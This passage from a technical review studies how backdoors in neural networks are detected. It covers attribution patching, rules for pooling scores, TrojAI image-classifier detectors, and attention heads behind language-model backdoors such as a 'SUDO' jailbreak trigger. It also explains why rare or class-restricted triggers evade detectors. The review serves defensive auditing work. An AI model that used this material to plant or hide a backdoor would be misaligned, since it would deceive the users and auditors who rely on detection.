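Suppose $z = 8$, so the attention weight is 0.9997, and the patch lowers $z$ by 10. The weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12. The slope at $z = 8$ is only 0.00034, so the straight-line approximation gives a drop of 0.0034, about 260 times too small. If a backdoor uses a head that attends almost entirely to a trigger token, the head's query and key could therefore have misleadingly low scores.

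To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly after replacing the query or key, and use the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The position-aware method of Haklay and colleagues recomputes attention in a similar way.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes $5 - 4.95 = 0.05$, a tenth of the true total.

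The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It then combines the absolute values of the $L$ estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lvert s_{\ell} \rvert.$$

Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 5, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight gives 0.05. The combined estimate is $5.4/9 = 0.6$, close to the true value of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both fixes AtP\*.

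Of the three neurons with the largest errors that GradDrop corrected on one prompt pair, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as this explanation predicts. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so it must have been underestimated for some other reason.

GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it for single prompt pairs and leave it out for larger samples. Auditors who use the max rule are closer to the single-prompt case even with a large sample, because one underestimated cell can make them miss the mechanism. GradDrop may then be worth using, even though it requires one backward run per layer.

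Attribution scores are also all zero when the output measure is the KL divergence from the model's usual predictions. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. For this reason, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* uses measures specific to each task. KL divergence would otherwise be a natural choice for an auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor does and might want to measure any change in the model's predictions. Exact patching works with KL divergence, but it requires a separate run for every cell.

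Scores that are too high are easier to deal with. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, then measure the highest-ranked components by exact patching. An auditor could check the 1,000 highest-scoring cells this way in about 1,000 runs. This would remove cells whose high scores came from approximation error, but not harmless cells with large real effects.

### Testing for missed components

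Even with both fixes, AtP\* can miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a test that puts an upper limit on the effects it has missed. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a random prompt pair and a random subset of components, including each component with a small probability such as 3%.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the output measure.
3. Repeat many times. For each component $c$, compute the average change $\bar\imath_+$ over subsets that contain it and the average change $\bar\imath_-$ over subsets that don't.

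If the effects of different components roughly add up, $\bar\imath_+ - \bar\imath_-$ estimates the effect of patching $c$ alone.

Unlike in the earlier tests, the null hypothesis here is that the component has an effect of at least $\theta$, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is small. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - \lvert \bar\imath_+ - \bar\imath_- \rvert}{\mathrm{SE}},$$

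where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. Kramár and colleagues apply the test to every component outside the top 1,024 in the AtP\* ranking. They conclude that none has an effect of $\theta$ or more only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for all of them, so the largest p-value applies to the whole group and no Bonferroni correction is necessary. The smallest $\theta$ that passes is the upper limit on missed effects at the chosen confidence level.

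With a single prompt pair, this limits the effect on that pair. With many prompt pairs, it limits only the average effect.

Component B in the earlier invented example adds 8 on three inputs out of 10,000, so its average effect is 0.0024. Suppose an auditor concludes from the test that no remaining component has an average effect above 0.01. This would be true of B, and more sampling would make the conclusion more certain. The auditor would miss the component they were looking for even though the test worked as intended. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of importance gives little weight to a component that matters on only one prompt. They saw a few such cases, such as components that responded to one particular name.

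The sample may not contain B's effect at all. Among 100,000 random subsets, about 3,000 would contain B, but on average only 0.9 of those would be paired with one of its three inputs, and there is a 41% chance that none would. The test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normal and not skewed, which rare large effects violate. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap when this assumption is in doubt, but a bootstrap resamples the observed data, so it can't reveal an effect that never occurred in the sample.

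An auditor who already has a suspicious input could use the single-prompt version to check whether AtP\* has missed a large effect on that input. Running it separately on every passage would multiply the compute required by the number of passages.

### Dividing by how often a component matters

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid much of the dilution because, as described earlier, they divide by a piece's total causal importance. A second network estimates this importance, $g$, as a number between 0 and 1 for each piece, or subcomponent, at every token. A value of 0 means that the model could do without the subcomponent there, and a value of 1 means that removing it would change the output. The influence of subcomponent 1 on subcomponent 2 over the whole dataset is

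$$\hat A = \frac{\sum g_1\, a_1\, \dfrac{\partial a_2}{\partial a_1}}{\left(\sum g_1\right)\,\mathrm{RMS}(a_2)},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations and $\mathrm{RMS}(a_2)$ is the typical size of $a_2$. Without the RMS factor, which only adjusts the scale, this is an average of the attribution scores weighted by $g_1$.

If B had an importance of 1 on its three inputs and 0 elsewhere, its weighted average would equal its conditional average of 8. Weighting by importance can also help when a component has a minor second function. In the earlier example, adding 0.02 on every other input reduced B's conditional average from 8 to 0.022. If the model could do without those small contributions, their importance would be 0 and the weighted average would stay at 8.

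This doesn't help if both functions matter. In the princess example, one subcomponent that contributes to "her" is active on female names and also in scientific text. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated functions, one for positive activations and one for negative. The average for such a subcomponent mixes the two functions and mostly reflects the more common one.

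A very rare mechanism might not get its own subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues' training method encourages rare subcomponents by penalizing each use of a subcomponent more heavily if that subcomponent is used often. But training also rewards reproducing the original model's output, and a mechanism that almost never acts has very little effect on that reward. The decomposition could therefore leave the mechanism out, or combine it with something else, with almost no increase in training loss.

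Their counts also exclude very rare subcomponents. Of 38,912 subcomponents, they count 9,972 as alive, meaning that their average importance over all tokens is above one in a million. If a four-token trigger phrase appeared in one of every 10,000 passages of 1,000 tokens, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on those four tokens and 0 elsewhere would average 0.4 in a million, so it would not count as alive. Most of the other 28,940 subcomponents are probably unused capacity, since giving the method more subcomponents did not increase the number alive. But that comparison used a similar cut-off of one activation per million tokens, so it couldn't reveal rarer ones. An auditor looking for a backdoor would have to examine the subcomponents below the cut-off too.

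Rare components also have noisier averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over three cells has a standard error of 0.58, compared with 0.01 for 10,000 cells. Among 10,000 harmless components with three active cells each, the highest average would typically be about 2.2 from noise alone. Multiplying each average by the square root of its number of active cells would give common and rare components the same noise level, but it would also reduce the advantage that the conditional average gives rare components.

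### Ranks and votes

Research on training data has a similar aggregation problem. An influence score estimates how much one training example helped or harmed the model's performance on one validation example. Many methods estimate it from gradients, one layer at a time, and then average over layers and validation examples. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that opposite scores can cancel in this average and that a few very large ones can dominate it. They tested two alternatives:

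- Rank: for each layer and validation example, rank all the training examples by influence, then add up the ranks.
- Vote: for each layer and validation example, give $k$ votes to the training example with the lowest influence, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. The training examples with the most votes are the most likely to be harmful.

Ranking and voting both ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. Vitel and Chhabra added synthetic noise to the training data for eight language tasks and fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They then removed the 30% of training examples that looked most harmful, retrained, and measured test accuracy. Ranking and voting often did better than averaging.

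That result may not carry over to rare effects. A noisy training example can harm performance on many validation examples, so it will rank as harmful in many of the rankings. A poisoned example that teaches a backdoor may affect only validation examples that contain the trigger. Vitel and Chhabra cite earlier work in which influence methods that averaged over all layers did poorly at identifying backdoors. They believe a better choice of layers and aggregation rule could improve influence methods, but their experiments did not include backdoors.

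If the three components in the invented example are ranked by absolute score on each input, with three points for the highest, two for the next and one for the lowest, C gets 29,997 points, A gets 19,997 and B gets 10,006. B comes last because it is lowest on 9,997 inputs. If only the highest score on each input earns a vote, C gets 9,997 votes, B gets three and A gets none. Voting puts B ahead of A because A is usually second but never highest. But voting discards the size of the effect, which is the strongest evidence that B is unusual. B would get the same three votes if its score on those inputs were 1.1 instead of 8.

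## Planted triggers in image classifiers

Much of the early research on backdoors used image classifiers, because a team can train hundreds of small ones, plant triggers in half of them, and count how many a detector finds. The largest collections come from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA and described in a final report by Reese and colleagues. In each round, teams built detectors for purpose-made sets of models and saw their results on a public leaderboard. Most of the methods date from 2019 to 2023 and are now of historical interest, since the networks were far smaller than current ones. But the experimenters knew which models had a backdoor, so they could measure how often pooled scores missed one.

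### Attributing a class the network did not predict

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, assume an auditor who has the network and a small set of correctly labelled clean images. The network behaves normally on these images, so attribution toward the class it predicts would mostly pick out normal behaviour. They therefore compute attribution toward a class that the network did not predict. For a picture of a stop sign, this counterfactual attribution measures how much each neuron adds to the score for, say, "speed limit", even though that class lost. The audit has five steps:

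1. Choose a class $k$. For each neuron in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, average the attribution toward $k$ over the clean images.
2. Rank the neurons by this average.
3. Excite the neurons from the top of the ranking down, a few more at a time, by setting each to twice the largest activation in the layer. Record how accuracy on the clean images falls.
4. Repeat for every class, which gives one accuracy curve per class.
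5. Give the curves to a second network, which extracts features from each curve, keeps the maximum of each feature over the classes, and outputs a verdict. This detector learns from models that the researchers have labelled as backdoored or benign.

In a backdoored network, the neurons that carry the trigger's signal should rank near the top for the attacker's target class. Sikka and colleagues call them ghost neurons because they indicate a trigger that none of the images contains. Exciting them imitates the trigger, so accuracy collapses after only a few top-ranked neurons are excited, whereas in a benign network it falls gradually.

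The method therefore averages over images and takes a maximum over classes. The maximum makes sense because only one class is the target. The average is more surprising, since a component that is off on every clean image scores zero under any rule. In the final layer, each class score is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. If the auditor attributes that score relative to a baseline of zero, a neuron's attribution is its weight times its activation, and the average is

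$$\alpha_{k,j} = w_{k,j}\,\bar z_j.$$

Here $w_{k,j}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to class $k$, and $\bar z_j$ is the neuron's mean activation on clean images. If the mean activation is zero, the score is zero no matter how large the weight is.

This means the method can work only if the trigger's neurons also respond to ordinary image features. Sikka and colleagues report that the ghost neurons responded to both. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues measured something similar in six backdoored classifiers. They compared how active the 1% of neurons most associated with the trigger were on clean images and on images carrying a reconstructed trigger. The neurons were 3.5 to 7.3 times as active with the trigger, but their activation on clean images was well above zero. In the terms of the earlier theory, such neurons give dense evidence. Their strong connection to the target class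 shows up on every clean image that activates them, so an average can find them.

### Whether training concentrates a trigger

Sikka and colleagues also argue that training pushes a trigger into a small number of neurons. They assume that the attacker wants the trigger to work despite small changes in, for example, its colour or position. Take the final layer of a network with two classes, labelled $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, and suppose that such changes can shift each activation by up to $\delta$ in the least helpful direction. In the worst case, this lowers the correct class's margin by $\delta\sum_j |w_j|$, so robust training minimizes

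$$g\Big(\delta\sum_j |w_j| - c\sum_j w_j z_j\Big),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function. Each training step changes $w_j$ in proportion to $c z_j$ minus $\delta$ times the sign of $w_j$. When $c = 1$ and the weight is positive, it grows if the activation exceeds $\delta$ and shrinks otherwise. With $\delta = 0.1$, a neuron that responds to the trigger at 0.3 gains weight, and one that responds at 0.05 loses it.

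The term $\delta\sum_j |w_j|$ works like a penalty on the total size of the weights, and such penalties tend to leave few nonzero weights. But this doesn't limit how many neurons keep nonzero weights. If 200 neurons respond at 0.3, all 200 gain weight. The argument also assumes the activations are fixed, although training changes them too. It applies equally to ordinary features, so a benign network trained for robustness might look concentrated as well.

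The experimental evidence for concentration is stronger. Wang and colleagues kept only the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer, set the rest to zero, and found that the attack still worked. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) removed about 1% of a network's neurons, and in most of their tests the trigger then succeeded less than 1% of the time. The backdoor in Khilar's language model seems to have been more spread out than those in these classifiers.

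### Triggers that work on only some classes

Sikka and colleagues tested their method on four sets of models, half of them backdoored. In each of five random splits, they trained the detector on 80% of the models and tested it on 10%. They also ran two rival methods on all four sets, Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) and one that searches for a single perturbation that fools the network on many images. The table gives AUCs.

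| Models | What varied | Counterfactual attribution | Universal perturbation | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 810 digit classifiers | 3 architectures, two kinds of small trigger | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 from TrojAI Round 1 | 3 architectures, polygon triggers that work on every class | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1,104 from Round 2 | 23 architectures, polygons and colour filters, triggers that work on one, two or all classes | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
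| 1,008 from Round 3 | As in Round 2, but trained on deliberately perturbed images | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Counterfactual attribution scores varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 between splits, so the difference between Rounds 2 and 3 means little. The fall from Round 1 to Round 2 is real, and a breakdown of Round 2 suggests a cause. The breakdown used a slightly different version of the detector, which scored 0.87 on Round 1 and 0.73 on Round 2.

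| Subset of Round 2 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trigger works on all classes | 0.95 |
| Trigger works on two classes | 0.63 |
| Trigger works on one class | 0.55 |
| Polygon triggers | 0.83 |
| Filter triggers | 0.65 |
| Higher share of poisoned training data | 0.78 |
| Lower share of poisoned training data | 0.62 |

The detector was nearly perfect when the trigger changed the prediction for images of any class, but barely better than guessing when the trigger worked on only one class. The first three scores average 0.71, close to the 0.73 for the whole round, so restricted triggers could explain the entire drop from Round 1.

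Sikka and colleagues attribute the gap between polygons and filters to the fact that a filter spreads over the whole image, which makes its neurons harder to find. But restricted triggers, which work on only one or two classes, may also explain much of the gap. Suppose half of the backdoors that work on all classes used filters. To score 0.95 on that group overall, the detector would need to score at least about 0.90 on its filters. It would then have to do very badly on restricted filters to average 0.65 on all filters.

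Restricted triggers may be so much harder to find because aggregation dilutes their attribution scores. In a network with 25 classes of equal size, a trigger that works on one class concerns 4% of the clean images. If its neurons respond partly to features of that class, their attribution toward the target appears mainly on that 4%, and averaging over all images shrinks it by a factor of 25. Alternatively, the network may implement a restricted trigger differently, for instance by combining the trigger with features of the source class across many neurons. No single neuron would then have a high score on any image, and a better rule for combining scores would not help.

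A simple change to the method could distinguish between these explanations, which the AUCs can't do. The auditor would average attributions within each source class, then take the maximum over pairs of source and target classes. With 25 classes, there would be 600 pairs instead of 25 targets, so the threshold would have to rise. If detection of single-class triggers still improved, then dilution was the problem.

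### Looking for an unusual class

Neural Cleanse also takes the most extreme class, but it looks for that class by trying to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to $t$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(t,\ f\big((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta\big)\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{pixels}} m.$$

The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it), $\Delta$ holds the replacement colours, $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ is its classification error. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch sends more than 99% of clean images to the target class. If that class has a planted trigger, a small change is already enough to produce it, so its patch should be unusually small.

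To find unusually small patches, they subtract each class's patch size from the median over classes and divide by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which estimates the standard deviation without letting a few outliers distort it. They flag any class for which this index is above 2. For example, if the median patch covers 60 pixels and the estimated standard deviation is 12, an 18-pixel patch has an index of 3.5. In their tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2.

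But a cut-off of 2 doesn't adjust for the number of classes. If patch sizes followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of harmless classes would be flagged by chance, or about 29 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people. The method flagged 23 harmless people in that model, as well as the true target. A Bonferroni correction for 1,283 tests would raise the cut-off to 3.95, just above the target's index of 3.91, so the test would have missed the backdoor. These calculations are only a rough guide, because patch sizes are skewed and can't be negative. Wang and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable, partly because those classes really are easier to attack.

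Having very few classes causes the opposite problem. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on TrojAI Round 1, where each model has five classes, and Sikka and colleagues suspect that the outlier test needs more classes to work well. Five patch sizes give a poor estimate of normal variation, especially when one of them may come from the backdoor. Sikka and colleagues also scored each model 1 if any class was an outlier and 0 otherwise. This discards information, but they found that using the index itself didn't help.

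The search also pools over images, requiring one patch that works on nearly all of them, whatever their class. A trigger that works on only one source class doesn't meet this requirement, so the search returns a larger patch instead, and the target class no longer stands out. Wang and colleagues recognize that an attacker could restrict a trigger this way to avoid detection, and they propose a modified search.

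Even a successful search may not recover the attacker's trigger. The reconstructed patches for simple square triggers appeared in the right place, but for two models with a more elaborate attack, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were much smaller than the originals. One original trigger covered 3,481 pixels and its reconstruction only 311. Each reconstruction still worked at least 97.5% of the time, which is enough to study what the backdoor does inside the network.

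### Looking for unusual neurons

Fine-pruning, an earlier method, ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data and removes the least active ones, on the theory that backdoor neurons are inactive when the trigger is absent. Sikka and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. Because fine-pruning removes both dormant backdoor neurons and unused ones, it doesn't need to tell them apart, which attribution cannot do. However, the auditor never learns which neurons held the backdoor, or whether there was one.

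Guan and colleagues found that fine-pruning had to remove about 25% of the neurons in their networks to disable the backdoors. The measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest why. If trigger neurons are moderately active on clean images, many harmless neurons are less active, and fine-pruning removes those first. The activity ranking also becomes unreliable with few clean images. A useful neuron that fires on 5% of images has a 60% chance of staying silent on all ten images in a sample, which would make it look dormant.

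Guan and colleagues propose Shapley pruning, which starts by reconstructing the trigger in the same way as Neural Cleanse. They then add the reconstructed patch to clean images and measure the attack success rate, the share of patched images that the network assigns to the target class. Because every patched image has a trigger, averaging over the images doesn't dilute the trigger's effect.

What remains is the problem of redundancy among neurons. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to run the attack. Removing one of them changes nothing, so a method that removes neurons one at a time would give both a score of zero. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players, instead averages a neuron's effect over every order in which the neurons could be removed:

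$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\big[v(S_{O,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{O,i})\big].$$

Here $v$ is the attack success rate with only the listed neurons present, and $S_{O,i}$ is the set of neurons that come after $i$ in the order $O$. In the example, each neuron is removed last in half of the orders, and removing it then lowers the success rate from 100% to 0%, so its value is 50 percentage points.

A real network has too many orders to compute this for all of them, so Guan and colleagues sample 50. They stop working through an order once the success rate drops below a threshold such as 20%, and they place promising neurons near the front more often. Of the 50 neurons this procedure ranked highest, 46 were among the top 70 in a much longer calculation with 5,000 orders.

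The next table gives some of their results with one clean image per class. Each cell lists accuracy on clean images, then attack success rate, both in percent. The Neural Cleanse column shows results for its repair step, which retrains the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

| Images and trigger | Before | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Shapley pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured square | 99.0 / 100 | 97.0 / 3.0 | 98.6 / 29.9 | 99.0 / 0.3 |
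| CIFAR-10 objects, coloured square | 86.1 / 99.6 | 35.4 / 10.2 | 79.0 / 46.3 | 85.6 / 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, coloured square | 97.0 / 99.6 | 96.3 / 6.2 | 96.7 / 4.8 | 96.9 / 0.5 |
| Traffic signs, subtle warping | 98.2 / 98.1 | 37.9 / 10.8 | 97.9 / 97.1 | 97.5 / 0.9 |

The comparison gives Shapley pruning an advantage, because the other methods were designed for much larger sets of clean data. Fine-pruning did improve when it was given more images. The result for warping is still striking, since a warp has no fixed patch to reconstruct. Guan and colleagues conclude that even triggers that differ from image to image depend on a few sensitive neurons, and that a rough reconstruction of the trigger is enough to find them.

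### Attribution with the trigger in view

An audit can fail because the attribution scores are bad or because the aggregation rule hides good scores. An auditor who has a triggered image can tell which by looking at the scores for that image alone. If the trigger or its neurons stand out there but disappear in the average over many images, the aggregation rule is hiding them. If they don't stand out even there, replacing the average with a maximum won't help.

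Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted backdoors in classifiers of everyday photographs. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network label the picture "bullfrog". They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images that contained a trigger patch and, for each image, calculated the correlation between the attribution map and the true position of the patch. These methods score pixels instead of neurons, so the test measures how well they recover the trigger.

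Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in output, beat it consistently. Five others did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Scores weren't pooled over images, so such pooling can't explain these failures.

The correlation is a strict measure, though. The patch covers about 8% of the image, and a map that highlighted exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48. An auditor would find such a map very useful, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a map is useless, but scoring below an edge detector is still a bad sign. Occlusion measures the effect of a real change, so its success also fits the earlier distinction between exact patching and its gradient approximation.

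Casper and colleagues also tried to find triggers through neurons, using clean images. They doubled the activation of each penultimate neuron in turn, selected the ten that raised the target class's score most on average, and generated images that strongly activated those neurons. People then viewed the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. This worked less well than generating images for the target class's output directly. The selection rule may be part of the problem. Doubling an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so the rule can't select a neuron that is inactive on clean images, and the average favours neurons that ordinarily contribute to the class's score. The researchers' own explanations are that triggers may depend on combinations of neurons and that a neuron's other features may distract the viewer.

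### Unknown cues and false alarms

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on images in which one class always carried an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of the youngest patients. A network trained this way learns to rely on the cue much as a backdoored network relies on its trigger, although the cue is far more common in the training data than a typical trigger.

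They compared attribution maps from models that relied on the cue with maps from normal models, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Three of their comparisons are relevant to an audit:

- Known cue: for a model that relies on the tag, how closely does the map of a tagged image match the tag's true position? Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 over four attribution methods and three tasks.
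- Unknown cue: on images without the tag, how similar are the maps from the two kinds of model? Scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.75. A high score means that an auditor with only clean images would see little difference.
- False alarm: when a normal model receives a tagged image, how closely does its map match the tag's position? Scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

The last result is the most troubling, because the maps highlighted the tag even though the normal models didn't use it. An auditor who saw such a map might reject a harmless model. The error is in the attribution maps themselves, so aggregating them can't correct it. Taking the maximum over many images would make it worse, since a single misleading map could decide the outcome.

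The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which Adebayo and colleagues would normally describe as weak similarity, so the maps differed between the two kinds of model. But two normal models trained from different starting points might differ as much, and without that comparison there is no null distribution against which to judge the scores.

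Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate how likely they would be to recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. When participants didn't know what cue to look for, no type of explanation led them to reject the faulty models conclusively. With attribution maps, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 whether or not participants knew of the possible cues. Only one method led informed participants to reject a faulty model. That method tests a model's dependence on concepts the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect a particular cue.

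Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that explanations contain more information than people can see. They first show that the similarity measures can't identify a useless method. On the unknown-cue comparison, an artificial method that produced pure noise scored 0.996, and an ideal one scored 0.991.

They then replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then taught the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 models in each. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining models, so 0.5 means guessing. The hardest case was images that contained no cue and came from a class unrelated to it. Attribution maps of these images showed nothing a person would recognize as a warning, but the classifier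 was right 98% to 100% of the time on pictures of simple 3D shapes and 59% to 69% of the time on flat shapes.

Even the lower figures could be useful to an auditor who pools predictions across images. If the classifier were right on 59% of images and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 images would be right about 97% of the time. Errors for the same model are probably correlated, so the real gain would be smaller. But this is again the dense case, where a sum or average works better than a maximum.

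The reply doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, using models they had built to rely on that cue. Someone who doesn't know the cue can't build those models. The detector of Sikka and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. They trained it on models with a variety of triggers, but the test models came from the same collection.

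### What later TrojAI results add

TrojAI concentrated on two approaches to detection, according to its final report of January 2026. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's parameters, and trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues consider inversion "arguably the most successful" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis is faster but became much less effective on large networks.

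Several TrojAI teams addressed weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. K-Arm switches between classes during the search, favouring those whose patch is small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. In one model, the target class's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimization, so an auditor who compared sizes too early would have dropped the right class. FeatureRE searches a network's internal features as well as the input pixels, so it can reconstruct image-wide style changes. TIJO handles models that take both an image and text, where the attacker has split the trigger between the two and neither half works alone. Searching for both halves together raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

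A search for triggers may find a small patch that turns one class into another merely because the two classes look alike. Ex-Ray checks for such false alarms by finding the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the network's answers. It then finds the corresponding set for the same images with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably exploits a natural difference between the classes. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, the check could dismiss a real backdoor as a natural difference if the backdoor's neurons also serve the target class, as Sikka and colleagues found that ghost neurons do.

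Attribution on clean inputs gave its best TrojAI results outside image classification. One team studied agents that move through a small simulated world and have to avoid lava. They computed how sensitive each agent's choices were to each part of its input in ordinary situations, and trained a classifier on those gradients and a measure of how varied the choices were. It reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a new set of environments without adjustment. In one example, a benign agent's attributions included strong negative values that steered it away from the lava, and these were missing from a backdoored agent's attributions. The classifier received the whole set of gradients, so it could learn how to combine them. Like the other trained detectors, it needed many examples already labelled as benign or backdoored.

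In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues also found that networks often acquire "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grass. An attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. An unusual neuron or class may therefore be a real weakness even if nobody planted it, and auditors can't determine intent from the scores. Removal is also unsolved. A repair may make a known attack almost completely ineffective, as Shapley pruning did, but the defender can't be sure that no vulnerability remains.

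Detection methods also transferred poorly between kinds of model, and teams needed substantial work to adapt a detector from images to text. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

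## Language-model backdoors studied with the trigger known

The best aggregation rule depends on how many cells an effect involves. Researchers who know the trigger for a language model's backdoor can measure that number by running the model with and without the trigger and recording which positions, attention heads and features change.

The comparison also removes the main difficulty of an audit, because the researcher decides how many prompts contain the trigger. With 100,000 components and a trigger in one of every 10,000 inputs, an average would need about 2.4 billion inputs for an even chance of detecting an effect of one noise unit. If half of the inputs contain the trigger, 96 inputs are enough. Experiments like this can show where a trigger acts, but not that an audit of ordinary text would have found it.

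### Attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads behind three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first, a trigger sentence makes the model label world news as sports. In the second, the model refuses any query that begins with "Current year: 2024". The third is a jailbreak in which the word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes the model comply.

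They score each head in three steps:

1. Average the head's activation at the last token of the prompt over 96 triggered prompts.
2. On a clean prompt $x$, replace the head's activation $a$ with this average $\bar a$, and measure how much more likely the attacker's output $y'$ becomes:
$$P(y' \mid x,\, a \leftarrow \bar a)^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$
3. Average the result over 1,000 clean prompts.

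The exponent, where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the output, converts the probability of the whole output into a typical probability per token. The final score is a signed mean over prompts at one position that the researchers chose in advance, so it isn't diluted by averaging over positions.

Most heads scored close to zero, and a few scored much higher. To check the ranking, Yu and colleagues set the highest-scoring heads to zero and tested the models on 256 triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, by number of heads set to zero.

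| Model and backdoor | 0 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100 | 98 | 95 | 29 | 10 |
| Llama, refusal | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 76 | 61 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen, wrong label | 92 | 90 | 85 | 60 | 31 |
| Qwen, refusal | 100 | 100 | 88 | 82 | 91 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 79 | 75 | 77 | 67 | 54 |

Removing about 3% of the heads cut attack success by over 90% in two of the six cases and by 9% to 67% in the other four. The abstract gives the reduction as over 90% without limiting it to those two cases, and a later version titled *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* repeats the claim.

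In the Llama refusal backdoor, one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20% on its own, yet the attack still worked 98% of the time with the top 16 heads removed. The score measures whether a head can help produce the behaviour, so redundant heads, like redundant neurons in image classifiers, can each score highly even though none is necessary.

Even the 70% in the table overstates the effect of removing heads. A replication of the refusal experiments, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, sorted the answers by quality. With 32 heads removed, Llama gave the exact refusal on 65% of triggered prompts but refused in some form on about 99%, often by changing "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". Removing only two heads from Qwen worsened its answers to clean prompts, so some of the heads that carry the backdoor also help answer ordinary prompts.

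Yu and colleagues had more success treating the heads as a group. They summed the average activations of the top 32 heads and inserted the sum into the model's internal state at one layer. At the best layer, this produced the attacker's behaviour on 27% to 100% of clean prompts, compared with at most 7% for randomly chosen heads. Many heads therefore seem to contribute to a common signal.

Other studies differ on how concentrated that signal is. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger, by forcing a single head in a critical layer to spread its attention evenly. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much broader effect in Llama 2. It measured how similarly pairs of heads distribute their attention over the prompt, with 1 meaning identically. The cutoff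 for the most similar 1% of pairs was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean prompts and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones, depending on the attack. If this covers every pair of the model's 1,024 heads, the top 1% is about 5,200 pairs, which must involve at least 103 heads. But heads that attend to the same tokens don't necessarily all help produce the attacker's output.

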